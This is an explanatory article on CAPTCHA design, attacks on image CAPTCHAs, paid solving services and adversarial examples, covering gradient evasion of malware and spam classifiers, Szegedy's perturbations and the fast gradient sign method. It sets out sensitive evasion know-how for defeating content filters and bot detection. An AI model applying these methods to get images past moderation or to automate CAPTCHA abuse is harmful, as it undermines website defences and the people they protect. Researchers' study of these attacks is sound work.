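# Adversarial images, CAPTCHA circumvention and the security of web systems

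## What CAPTCHAs and image classifiers do, and how an error can help an attacker

A CAPTCHA is an automated test that most people can pass and most programs cannot, at least when the test is new. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Websites use CAPTCHAs to keep out bots, which are programs that fill in forms or load pages as if they were visitors. The visitor usually has to type a warped word shown in a picture, or pick the photographs in a grid that show an object such as a bus. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "bus", "dog" or "handgun". Websites also run classifiers, mostly to find images they want to block or hide.

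To get a bot past a CAPTCHA, an attacker can run a classifier that identifies the pictures. To get a forbidden picture past a website's filter, an attacker has to make the website's own classifier misidentify it. Between 2013 and 2015, researchers showed how easily they could cause such errors with adversarial examples, images with small, deliberate changes that mislead a classifier while a person still sees what the picture shows. Some warned that websites were vulnerable. Solving a CAPTCHA is a different problem, because a program normally passes by identifying the pictures correctly.

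### What a CAPTCHA protects

*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003), which formally defined the test, gives online polls as one use. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked readers which American university had the best graduate school in computer science. It recorded voters' IP addresses to prevent repeat votes, but students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Other uses in the paper include protecting free email services, where bots were opening thousands of accounts a minute, and login pages, where a program can try one password after another. Microsoft's patent *Human performance in human interactive proofs using partial credit* adds ticket sales, blog comments, domain registration and free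 file storage.

One vote or one new email account does no harm, but a program that repeats the act ten thousand times does. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, therefore treats the test as a matter of economics more than of cryptography. The task takes a person little effort but a program a lot, so the website uses it to burden anyone who registers accounts, posts forms or scrapes pages (copies their content in bulk) at machine speed.

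### Where the answer key comes from

A website has to grade these tests without a human examiner, so it must already have the answer key to each challenge. Von Ahn, Blum and their co-authors set the condition that a computer must be able to produce instances of a problem together with their solutions. Otherwise, the problem is useless for a CAPTCHA, even if it is hard for computers to solve.

Distorted text easily meets the condition. The program picks a random string, draws it and warps the drawing, so it already has the answer and never has to read the result. The 2003 paper also describes PIX, a version for pictures, in which the program picks a labelled picture at random, distorts it, sends it with a list of possible labels and starts a timer. The visitor passes by returning the right label in time. One instance, Animal-PIX, offered twenty animals to choose from.

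Ordinary photographs are harder to come by because somebody has to label each one. Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007), in *Asirra*, solved this through a partnership with Petfinder.com, a site that finds homes for stray animals and had three million pictures that volunteers had already labelled. Asirra, a CAPTCHA from Microsoft Research, displayed 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asked the visitor to pick out the cats, which people managed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. Yu and Yan point out in *Security Design in Human Computation Games* that Asirra used the Petfinder database both to generate and to grade its challenges, so Microsoft kept it confidential.

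That secrecy breaks a rule of the original definition. Von Ahn, Blum and their co-authors assumed that an attacker knows everything about the test except the random choices behind each challenge, and they ruled out relying on a secret database for security. Anyone who obtains the database can pass without any advance in AI. Microsoft's inventors accepted that weakness in exchange for a much wider gap between human and program performance than distorted text offered at the time.

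Visitors themselves are a third source of answers. reCAPTCHA, which Google bought in 2009, began as a way to transcribe old books and newspapers. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *reCAPTCHA*, describe how the service showed each visitor two scanned words. It already had the answer to one, the "control" word, and graded the visitor on it. Text-recognition software had failed to read the other, and the visitor's answer counted as a vote on what it was. If the first three visitors agreed on a reading that neither of two recognition programs had produced, the word joined the pool of control words.

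*Image based CAPTCHA challenges* (Liu, Shet and colleagues, 2017), a Google patent, applies the scheme to photographs. An image counts as "known" if it comes with a description or if a machine learning model has labelled it with enough certainty. Images below that threshold are "unknown", and the system mixes them with known ones to collect votes. Some of the answers used to check users can therefore come from a classifier. The patent does not establish what Google has run in practice.

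### How a website grades the response

The simplest rule requires an exact match. In one of the patent's examples, the visitor must select every picture known to show a dog and no picture known to show something else. The unknown picture does not affect the result. Liu and his co-inventors also allow looser rules, under which a visitor who comes close may pass if other information about the person or device looks right, and one who solves the puzzle perfectly may still fail.

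Even a low solve rate (the share of challenges a program passes) is useful to an attacker, who can have the program try again and again with almost no effort. Von Ahn, Maurer and their co-authors considered a CAPTCHA broken at a solve rate of 5%, and cited a convention that programs should pass no more than once in 10,000 attempts. If a program passes one challenge in ten, requiring two passes in a row cuts its chance to one in a hundred, but also doubles the work for everyone else.

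The formal definition of 2003 expresses this trade in three numbers. A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β, and if any program that passes with probability greater than η could be used to solve a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. The website depends on the gap between β and η, but nobody can prove that the gap will last. Von Ahn, Blum and their co-authors counted the human brain as a program that passes the test, and they saw no way to prove that another program could not.

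### What an image classifier does

Developers build a classifier from training images, each with a label that names its class. The program receives an image as a list of numbers and outputs a class. A training procedure compares the output with the label, adjusts the program's internal parameters to reduce the difference, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. After that the classifier can label pictures it has never received before. (An answer key makes good training material. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, hosts photographs from Asirra as a dataset for cat-or-dog classifiers.)

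A classifier chooses from a set of classes fixed in advance, so one that has only "cat" and "dog" will label a lizard as one or the other. It usually also gives a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the calculation favours the chosen class. A classifier can still be wrong when the score is 0.99.

A website needs a threshold to act on the score. Suppose a filter blocks every upload that scores above 0.8 for "graphic violence". A harmless picture that it blocks is a false positive, and a violent picture that it lets through is a false negative. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives, so a website cannot simply set it low enough to catch every violent picture. On a large website, even a low false positive rate blocks many harmless pictures. If 1,000 of a million uploads are violent, a filter that misses 5% of the violent pictures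 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest lets 50 violent pictures through and blocks 9,990 harmless ones.

Several common defences work this way:

- Spam filters classify the pictures in an email as well as its text, because a spammer can put the sales pitch into an image.
- Safe-search filters keep sexual or violent pictures out of search results.
- Content moderation systems check what users upload to social networks and marketplaces, and either block a picture or send it to a human reviewer.
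- Image search sorts pictures by what they show, and also serves to find copies.

Von Ahn, Blum and their co-authors anticipated that last use. They remarked that copyright owners would benefit from a program that recognises slightly distorted versions of an original image, an ability that would also defeat their CAPTCHA.

### Who runs the classifier, and who pays for its errors

A CAPTCHA might show a grid of photographs and ask the user to select every motorcycle. If an attacker's bot uses a classifier that labels one of the motorcycles "bicycle", the bot leaves that square blank, fails the challenge and does not get an account. The error protects the website, and the attacker needs a better classifier to get in.

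The same photograph could also be given to a safe-search filter. Here the classifier belongs to the defender and decides whether the picture is too violent for a child's search results. If it wrongly returns "harmless", the picture appears. The error helps anyone who wanted to get the picture past the filter, and gives them a reason to cause more errors like it.

The CAPTCHA solver and the filter both need correct labels, but an attacker relies on the solver and a website relies on the filter. Classification errors therefore hinder the attacker in the first case and expose the website in the second. On its face, a discovery about how to make classifiers fail is bad for filters and does not help anyone solve CAPTCHAs. More accurate classifiers, by contrast, strengthen filters and weaken CAPTCHAs.

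False positives mostly annoy honest users, but an attacker who wants a rival's harmless photographs taken down could try to make the defender's classifier flag them by mistake.

### When an error could help someone pass a CAPTCHA

There are exceptions, at least in principle. Each depends on how the website has built its test.

An error can help an attacker when a website uses a classifier's labels as the answer key. Suppose the website's model has labelled a photograph of a fox as "dog" with high confidence, and the picture goes into the pool of known images. A person asked to select the dogs skips the fox and fails, while a bot whose classifier makes the same mistake selects it and passes. The bot's error has to match the one in the key, so having an inaccurate classifier is not enough. An attacker who could get altered pictures into the pool might plant matching errors deliberately. The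 test described in *Video CAPTCHAs* has a similar weakness. Visitors describe a video in three words and pass if one of the words appears in an automatically generated set of tags, so a wrong tag becomes an acceptable answer.

Visitors' votes can correct errors in a CAPTCHA's answer key. Liu and his co-inventors proposed dropping a known image once enough visitors disagree with its label. But an attacker could also submit false votes to introduce errors. Von Ahn, Maurer and their co-authors considered this risk for reCAPTCHA and dismissed it, because a program would have to guess three control words correctly to install one false answer, with odds of one in 10<sup>15</sup>. Those odds assume blind guessing, and a program that could read the control words would have a much better chance.

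Another exception is lenient grading, which lets a solver pass despite a mistake, although a mistake is still never better than a right answer. Microsoft's inventors calculated the effect for a challenge with 12 pictures and two classes. A classifier that guesses at random, and so is right half the time, gets all 12 right once in 4,096 attempts on average. If the website also accepts 11 out of 12, the classifier passes about once in 315 attempts. The effect is more worrying with a good classifier. By the same arithmetic, one that is right on 90% of pictures would pass 28% of strict challenges and 66% of lenient ones.

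The inventors' remedy was to forgive a near miss only if the visitor's next attempt was right or nearly right. In their experiments this cut the share of people rejected after two challenges from 2.8% to 0.4%, while the coin-tossing program's odds of passing rose only from one in 4,096 to one in 3,957. Leniency therefore need not weaken security much against a weak solver, though the calculation is less reassuring for a strong one.

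The remaining exception is a bot detector that is a classifier. Many websites now judge visitors partly or wholly by risk scoring, which uses data about the browser and the visitor's behaviour and may involve no puzzle. Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* returns a score from 0.0 (very likely a bot) to 1.0 (very likely a legitimate visitor), and the website decides how to use it. If "bot" is the class the detector is meant to find, a bot with a high score is a false negative. It gets in because the defender's software made an error, as when a safe-search filter lets through a photograph it should have blocked.

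*Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* (McNeal, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Google was testing a check in which visitors wave or make other gestures at a webcam. Google's software locates points on the hand in the video and decides whether the visitor is real. A visitor who cannot do the gesture gets a visual or audio challenge instead. An attacker would not need to recognise anything beyond the gesture check's instruction, but would need a video that the software wrongly accepts as a live human hand.

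## Attacks on CAPTCHAs and spam filters before deep learning, 2003 to 2013

Von Ahn and colleagues could not prove that programs would keep failing CAPTCHAs, but they argued that either outcome would be useful, and called this a "win-win situation". A CAPTCHA tells people and bots apart until a program passes it. That would mean somebody had solved a hard AI problem, and the solution should be valuable in itself.

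The bargain leaves out two kinds of attack that became common over the next ten years. An attacker might exploit a flaw in a test's design without solving a hard problem, or might pay a person to answer.

### The argument for hard AI problems

CAPTCHAs borrow an idea from cryptography. Some widely used encryption is secure only while nobody can factor very large numbers quickly, which cryptographers assume because many able people have tried and failed. A CAPTCHA depends on a similar assumption that programs can't solve a particular AI problem, such as reading warped words. Von Ahn and colleagues conceded that many AI researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually, but they expected factoring to get easier too. They thought a hard AI problem might even be the safer assumption, since somebody might build a quantum computer, which could factor large numbers quickly.

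They also thought that breaking a CAPTCHA would do less harm than breaking encryption. An encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades, but a CAPTCHA only has to hold while someone answers it. If a program later breaks the test, the website can switch to another, and the accounts already screened are unaffected. The program that breaks a CAPTCHA is also useful for other things, while fast factoring is useful mainly for breaking codes.

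They worked out in detail how to send hidden messages. Alice sends Bob ordinary photographs, choosing each so that its label, combined with a secret key, tends to encode the bit she wants to send. A censor may distort the photographs on the way, but Bob can recover the message if he has a program that still recognises them.

They also proved that passing some idealised tests amounts to solving a problem. One such test, MATCHA, displays two pictures and asks whether the second is a distorted version of the first. A program that answers well can also be used to undo distortions. To find out which picture a distorted image came from, someone can pair the image with every picture in the database, run the program on each pair and pick one of the matches.

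If a program passes MATCHA with probability η and the database holds N pictures, the proof guarantees that the program can identify at least a fraction η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)) of distorted images. With 1,000 pictures and a program that passes 99% of the time, this lower bound is 4.7%. That is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but far short of solving computer vision.

The distorted-word tests on real websites had no such proof behind them. Computer vision researchers Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that passed Yahoo's test about 80% of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues welcomed this as progress in reading text, the kind of benefit they had promised from a broken CAPTCHA. But they acknowledged that a test without a proof may have weaknesses specific to it, and asked researchers to look for methods that would work on more than one test, which an attacker who only wants thousands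 of email accounts has no reason to do.

### Why designers turned to photographs

Making distorted text harder for programs also makes it harder for people. *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses* (Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell, 2011) cited human accuracy of 98% on digits alone and 82% on a mix of digits, uppercase and lowercase letters. The larger character set had less effect on a classifier, whose accuracy dropped from 100% to 92% when it had few training examples. More examples would recover most of that loss.

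Photographs seemed better suited to telling people from programs. A person can tell a cat from a dog in almost any pose, light or setting, and in 2007 no program did so reliably. Elson and colleagues expected computers to have at best a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing Asirra, their test with 12 photographs of cats and dogs, "barring a major advance in machine vision". Random guessing would succeed once in 4,096 attempts on average, so they presumably assumed there would be other safeguards.

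Asirra's prospects looked much worse by March 2008, and without a major advance in machine vision.

### Golle's attack on Asirra

Golle (2008), in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, used support vector machines, then a standard kind of classifier, to tell Asirra's cats from its dogs with 82.7% accuracy. A support vector machine treats each picture as a point in a high-dimensional space and looks for the boundary that separates two classes with the widest margin. It then classifies a new picture by which side of the boundary it falls on.

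To turn a picture into a point, Golle used 15,760 colour features and 5,000 texture features, which are measurements that a program can take from any picture. The colour features recorded which colours appeared in which parts of the picture, and the texture features recorded how closely any spot in it resembled one of a set of small sample patches. No feature represented a body part such as an ear or a muzzle, and the classifier told cats from dogs by statistical differences between their photographs.

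Golle needed only 13,000 labelled images, less than half a percent of the number in the Petfinder database, which Microsoft kept confidential. When every challenge in a test uses the same question, attackers can collect training material from the challenges and only have to label it.

An accuracy of 82.7% per picture does not sound like much of a threat, because a visitor must get all 12 right. If the errors are independent, the chance is 0.827 multiplied by itself 12 times:

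0.827<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.102

Golle reports 10.3%, and the difference comes from rounding the accuracy. (The research institute SRI lists a version of Golle's abstract with 80.6% and 7.5%, probably from an earlier draft, since it describes a single support vector machine instead of a combination.) Golle cites an estimate from the original Asirra paper that machine vision attacks would succeed 0.2% of the time, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 60% per picture. Raising that accuracy to 82.7% multiplied the solve rate by about fifty, because the solve rate is the accuracy per picture raised to the 12th power.

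### Why one pass in ten can be enough

Repeated attempts cost a bot's operator almost nothing, and a bot with a solve rate of 10.3% gets about one account for every ten attempts. Ten thousand accounts would take about 97,000 attempts.

Websites can hinder bots by limiting failed attempts. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues reported in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) that many forums blocked an IP address after five to seven failures. Under that rule, a bot with Golle's classifier would get an average of 0.6 to 0.8 accounts from each address before it was blocked, so it would need one or two addresses per account. A bot with a solve rate of 0.2% would need roughly 70 to 100. The limit therefore stops a weak solver almost completely, but a solver like Golle's remains practical for anyone with many addresses, such as a criminal who controls a network of hijacked computers.

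Asirra's designers had proposed a more flexible limit called a token bucket, which gives each visitor an allowance that shrinks with failures and refills over time. The patent application *Counteracting Random Guess Attacks Against Human Interactive Proofs with Token Buckets* ties these allowances to IP addresses and browsing sessions. A website might, for instance, require anyone who has run out to pass two challenges in a row, which would cut the solve rate of Golle's classifier from 10.3% to about 1.1%. Most people would never notice the limit because they rarely fail.

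Golle found that the token bucket helped, but he recommended against the designers' other idea, partial credit for visitors who get 11 of the 12 pictures right. Partial credit barely helps a program that guesses at random, but a classifier with 82.7% accuracy gets exactly 11 right 26% of the time, more than twice as often as it gets all 12.

Golle wrote that Asirra, with the right safeguards, still offered an appealing balance between usability and security. This seems fair for 2008, but the safeguards made the test depend on IP addresses and failure counts as well as on the difficulty of recognising animals.

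Asirra later served AI research, much as intended in the 2003 bargain. BigDATAwire (2013) reported in October on a contest to tell cats from dogs in Asirra's photographs, held on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. The article still gave Golle's 82.7% accuracy as the state of the art.

Other image tests did not do much better. In *Attacks and Design of Image Recognition CAPTCHAs*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2010) reviewed the existing schemes, attacked some that nobody had yet broken and tried to explain why the others had failed. They attributed the failures partly to the use of small, fixed sets of object types, all of which a classifier could learn in advance.

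Their own proposal, Cortcha, avoids a fixed set. The program cuts an object out of a photograph and fills the hole. The visitor must then choose the missing object from several candidates and put it back. Cortcha needs no labelled pictures because the removed object is the answer. People did slightly better on Cortcha than on Google's text CAPTCHA but took longer. Its security still depended on a guess that programs would remain unable to use the context around an object.

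### How one program passed 13 text CAPTCHAs

Most websites kept using text CAPTCHAs. In 2011 Bursztein and colleagues tested a program called Decaptcha on 15 text schemes from popular websites and CAPTCHA providers, and it broke 13. They counted a scheme as broken if the program got at least 1% of its answers right. They thought the older goal of one success in 10,000 was too strict, since random guesses sometimes succeed.

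To read a distorted word, Decaptcha cleans up the image, cuts it into pieces that should each contain one character, tidies the pieces, identifies each character and corrects the result, for example with a spelling checker. The hard part was segmentation, finding where one character ends and the next begins. Identifying single characters was easy, since many classifiers of the time exceeded 97% accuracy on a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the choice of classifier made little difference.

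Designers had three main ways to prevent segmentation: hiding the text in a confusing background, drawing lines through it, or pushing the characters together until they touched, which Bursztein and colleagues call collapsing. The table gives the share of Decaptcha's answers that were correct. The program could skip a challenge when its confidence was low, so its solve rate over all challenges may be lower.

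| Main defence | Correct answers by scheme |
|---|---|
| Confusing background | Captcha.net 73%, NIH 72%, Blizzard 70%, Authorize 66%, Reddit 42%, Skyrock 2% |
| Lines through the text | Slashdot 35%, Digg 20%, CNN 16% |
| Collapsed characters | Megaupload 93%, eBay 43%, Baidu 5%, Google 0%, reCAPTCHA 0% |
| Not stated | Wikipedia 25% |

Background images gave CAPTCHAs little protection. Blizzard, a games company, put its text over random screenshots from its games, but the letters stood out in colour so that people could see them. Decaptcha kept only the parts of the image whose colour was close to a possible letter colour.

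Collapsing protected Google's CAPTCHA well but eBay's poorly. Decaptcha could not detect where eBay's characters met, but every eBay challenge had six digits of roughly equal width, so it could estimate where to cut. Google varied both the number and width of its characters, and its scheme had survived more than four years of use. Slashdot used dictionary words, and relying more heavily on the spelling checker raised Decaptcha's share of correct answers there from 24% to 35%.

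CAPTCHAs were promoted in 2003 partly on the promise that breaking one would advance artificial intelligence, but it is hard to see what advance came from this work. Although the paper's general tool beat seven of the schemes without any new algorithm, much of its success came from regularities that the designers could have removed. For example, eBay always used six digits, and knowing this does not help a program read text in general. The paper's advice to designers was accordingly modest: vary the number and size of the characters, use lines or collapsing with care, and keep an alternative scheme ready for when the current one is broken.

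### What it costs to pay a person

An attacker could also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs instead of automating the task. Motoyama and colleagues studied this market as customers of eight services and as workers.

A program that opened email accounts in bulk, for example, would send the picture from each CAPTCHA to a solving service. The service passed it to a worker, who typed the answer, and the program entered it on the website a few seconds later. In one case the customer paid $2 for a thousand answers and the worker received $1.

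Wages for solving CAPTCHAs fell quickly as recruiting moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Advertisements offered up to $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2007, about $1.50 by the middle of 2008 and $0.75 in 2010, when some workers earned $0.50. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per thousand and waited a median of 14 seconds for an answer. Seven of the eight services had accuracy rates of 86% to 89% or higher, and the eighth about 80%. At $2 per thousand, a correct answer cost about a quarter of a cent.

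Software had trouble competing at that price. The researchers tested a specialised solver for reCAPTCHA, which passed 30% of challenges from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009. News of the solver appeared in December 2009, and by late January reCAPTCHA was using new images that it could not handle. (This also puts the 0% in the table above into perspective, since it applies only to the version that Decaptcha faced.)

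Suppose a new solver costs $10,000 to develop and has a solve rate of 30%. The same money would buy 20 million answers from workers at $0.50 per thousand, so the solver would need over 65 million attempts to become cheaper. A website that monitors its overall pass rate would probably notice and change the test long before then. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried software and given up: "It is a big waste of time."

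This led Motoyama and colleagues to conclude that the contest between CAPTCHA designers and solving software favoured the defender, which is unusual in computer security. In most such contests the attacker produces new material, such as a virus, and the defender has the harder task of recognising it. With CAPTCHAs, the website produces the material and the attacker has to recognise it. The researchers acknowledged that a technological breakthrough could change this.

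Attackers could also get past CAPTCHAs by paying people to solve them. Krebs on Security (2010), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, described CAPTCHAs as "little more than a speed bump" for people who create bogus accounts in bulk. In January 2012 the site reported that workers on one solving site could make significant money only by recruiting others to work under them.

CAPTCHAs still met the 2003 definition, since people passed and programs mostly failed, but the definition does not require the person who passes to be the one who wants the account. Attackers could pay other people a quarter of a cent per answer, so a CAPTCHA deterred those whose accounts or forum posts were each worth less than that, and hardly anyone else.

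### Spammers distort text too

Spam filters of the early 2000s mostly classified emails by their words. Spammers got around them by putting the words into a picture, which text filters could not read. Filter developers added character recognition software, and by about 2006 spammers were using speckled backgrounds, stray lines, odd colours and wavy letters to try to defeat it.

Spammers use these methods for the same purpose as text CAPTCHA designers, so that customers can read the advertisement but software cannot. Here, though, the spammer produces the images and the defender has to recognise them. The advantage that Motoyama and colleagues found for CAPTCHA designers therefore goes to the attacker, who can generate a slightly different picture for every message.

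The filter has an advantage over a CAPTCHA solver, which must return the exact word, because it can classify a picture as spam without reading the text. Developers could train support vector machines on the colours, textures and shapes of whole pictures, much as Golle did to tell cats from dogs, or look for near-copies of known spam pictures. Heavy distortion can even make spam easier to detect, because legitimate pictures rarely contain wavy text and speckles.

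### Filtering as a game

Each of these changes was a response to the other side's last move, and a filter trained on last month's spam does not account for such responses. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated the problem as a game between the filter and the spammer. The filter gains from correct decisions and loses from errors. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with each change to it, since a disguised advertisement may sell less.

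They worked this out for naive Bayes, a simple and popular type of spam filter. It gives each word a weight according to how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose an advertisement is 2 points over. Replacing "free" would take off 1.5 points but weaken the pitch, while adding an innocent word such as "meeting" would take off 0.5 and barely affect the pitch. The spammer does best by choosing the changes that remove at least 2 points with the smallest loss, provided that the loss is less than the message will earn.

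The filter can make the same calculation. An ordinary filter estimates how likely a spammer would be to write a given message. The filter of Dalvi and colleagues also adds the probabilities of all the other spam messages that a spammer would have disguised as this one. An email with a sales pitch and an unusual amount of office vocabulary therefore looks more suspicious. In their experiments on spam, this filter did much better than ordinary naive Bayes against an optimal spammer.

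The result depends on the strong assumption that each player knows the other's costs and the filter's parameters. The calculation also stops at the spammer's best move against the ordinary filter and the filter's reply, whereas a real spammer would then adapt to the new filter. Even so, the paper gave a definite meaning to the claim that a classifier is secure. Such a claim has to specify what the attacker knows, what the attacker wants and what each change costs.

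### Biggio's attack by gradient

An evasion attack changes an input so that a classifier already in use fails to flag it. This is easy for a spammer facing a naive Bayes filter, because each word contributes a fixed amount to the message's total score. In many other classifiers, the effect of one change depends on all the others. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) offered a method that works against several widely used types, including support vector machines and neural networks.

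Let x<sub>0</sub> be the original malicious input, written as a list of numbers, and x the altered version. The classifier computes a score g(x) and flags the input if the score is above zero. The attacker then looks for the x that makes

g(x) − λ · p(x)

as small as possible, subject to the condition d(x, x<sub>0</sub>) ≤ d<sub>max</sub>. Here d measures how far the altered version is from the original, and d<sub>max</sub> is the most that the attacker can afford to change. In the spam game each change had its own price, while here the attacker has a fixed budget.

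The term p(x) estimates how common harmless inputs are near x, and λ sets its weight. The term is included because the score may be nearly flat far from all the training examples, which leaves the search with no direction to follow. Rewarding closeness to harmless examples keeps the search in regions where the classifier has learned something, and makes the altered input resemble a harmless one.

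The search uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would rise or fall with a small change in each number. At each step, the attacker makes a small change in the direction that lowers the total fastest, then goes back to the nearest permitted point if the change has exceeded the budget. The gradient gives a good change each time, so the attacker does not have to try every combination, which would be impractical even for a short list of numbers.

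An attacker needs the classifier's internal parameters to calculate the gradient exactly. Biggio and colleagues tested attackers with this perfect knowledge and weaker ones who had to train a substitute classifier on similar data and attack that, hoping the result would also get past the original.

They chose malware in PDF files as their main test. A PDF consists of objects marked with keywords, and the detectors they attacked judged a file by how often certain keywords occurred. Removing an object might break the malicious code, but adding one does not affect it, so they allowed the attack only to increase the counts. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, reports that fewer than ten added keywords were enough to evade a linear support vector machine.

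Detectors with curved boundaries were also vulnerable, which contradicted an earlier result. Developers therefore could not solve the problem simply by replacing a flat-boundary classifier with a more complicated one.

The implications for detectors in use are less certain. The attacker had to know which features the detector counted, and extra keywords would not fool a detector that also ran the file and monitored its behaviour. PDF files are also unusually easy to modify, because an attacker can add three more copies of a keyword without breaking the file. With most programs, an attacker who has found feature values that evade detection still has to build a program that has those values and runs.

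This is less of a problem with images, because the numbers are pixel brightnesses and any of them can change a little. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes a small demonstration in which Biggio and colleagues altered a picture of a handwritten 3. It still looked like a 3 to any person, but a support vector machine classified it as a 7. Researchers later used the same kind of optimisation to create adversarial images for deep networks.

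## Images that fool deep networks, 2013 to 2015

Biggio and colleagues fooled a support vector machine with their altered digit, but by 2013 the most accurate image classifiers were deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple calculations. The best known was AlexNet, which set a record in 2012 on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

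Three papers from December 2013 to December 2014 showed that adversarial examples could fool deep networks, and that these networks could confidently label images that meant nothing to people.

### The smallest change that alters a label

Two photographs that look identical to a person should get the same label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether deep networks do this by searching for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label.

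Let x be an image, written as m numbers between 0 and 1, let f be the classifier and let l be the wrong label. The task is to find the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖<sub>2</sub> subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]<sup>m</sup>

Here ‖r‖<sub>2</sub> is the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The first condition requires the wrong label, and the second keeps every number within the valid range of brightness. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce the wrong label, whereas Biggio and colleagues had limited the size of the change and looked for the lowest score.

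This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network. They therefore solved an easier one:

minimise c · |r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]<sup>m</sup>

The loss is low when the network favours the wrong label, and c sets the penalty for changing the image. The researchers adjusted c to find a small change that still produced the wrong label, but the method does not guarantee the smallest possible change.

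"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) found that slight changes to an image could make a network misclassify it, and this worked for every image and network tested. The paper shows randomly selected photographs altered so that AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The paper magnified the differences tenfold to make them visible.

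Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The effect depends much more on which pixels become lighter and which darker than on the total amount of change.

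"Intriguing properties of neural networks" offered only a partial explanation of adversarial examples. It gave an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a difference between two inputs. Multiplying the limits for the eight layers gives about 790,000, so a tiny difference at the input could in principle become a huge one at the output. A small value would have ruled out adversarial examples, but because this is only an upper limit, a large value does not prove that they exist.

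They also suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny "pockets" scattered among normal images, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. Every image would then have an adversarial example close by, but a test set would almost never contain one. That would explain how a network could do well on tests and still be easy to fool.

### Transfer between networks

If adversarial examples fooled only the network they were made for, an attacker would need that network's parameters. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and training small networks on each. They made adversarial examples against one network and gave them to the others. The table shows how many each network got wrong.

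| Network given the images | Smallest change (0.062) | Enlarged change (0.1) | Random noise (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network under attack | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Different layer sizes, same training digits | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same layer sizes, different training digits | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes that fooled one network rarely fooled another trained on different digits. They produced an error rate of 5.9%, against 2.4% for noise of about the same size, probably because they only just push an image across the first network's decision boundary, and the second network's boundary may lie slightly further away. Enlarging the changes by more than half raised the error rate to 43%.

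An attacker could therefore train a substitute on other data and still fool the original fairly often, though the change to the image had to be more visible. Biggio and colleagues had also used substitutes, but trained them on data similar to the target's. The networks in this experiment were very small by later standards, and it did not measure transfer between networks trained on photographs.

### Why small changes add up

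Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks were vulnerable because their response to an image was too simple, and in particular too close to linear. Researchers had previously suspected that the complexity of the response made them vulnerable. They also rejected the idea that adversarial images lay in scattered pockets.

A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs, as the naive Bayes spam filter does. If w is the list of weights and η the change to the image, the new score is

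w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The score rises most if the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the score rises by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each change stays the same.

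Take an invented linear classifier for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, which makes 150,528 inputs. Let the average absolute weight be 0.01 and let each input change by 1/255, a single brightness step:

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a shift of 5.9 can raise a probability from 5% to 95%. If each input instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.015 when every weight has the same size. This is why a network can classify a very noisy image correctly and still misclassify an image after a change too small for people to see.

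The shift in score also depends on the number of inputs. An MNIST digit has only 784 pixels, so with the same weights, changing every pixel by one brightness step would shift the score by only 0.03. An attacker generally has to change each pixel much more to fool a classifier of small images.

### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from parts that are nearly so, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack designed for a linear model should therefore damage a deep one as well. Their fast gradient sign method computes

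x′ = x + ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> J(θ, x, y))

The loss J, which training is meant to reduce, measures how far the network's output is from the correct label y, and θ stands for the network's parameters. As in Biggio's attack, the gradient ∇<sub>x</sub> J shows which way to change each pixel value. The sign function replaces each component of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel value changes by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

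The method needs one gradient calculation per image, where Szegedy and colleagues had to run a long search. It does not find the smallest change or let the attacker choose the wrong label, but it is fast enough to produce adversarial examples by the thousand. (Later methods repeat the step many times, including some that add protective noise to CAPTCHAs.)

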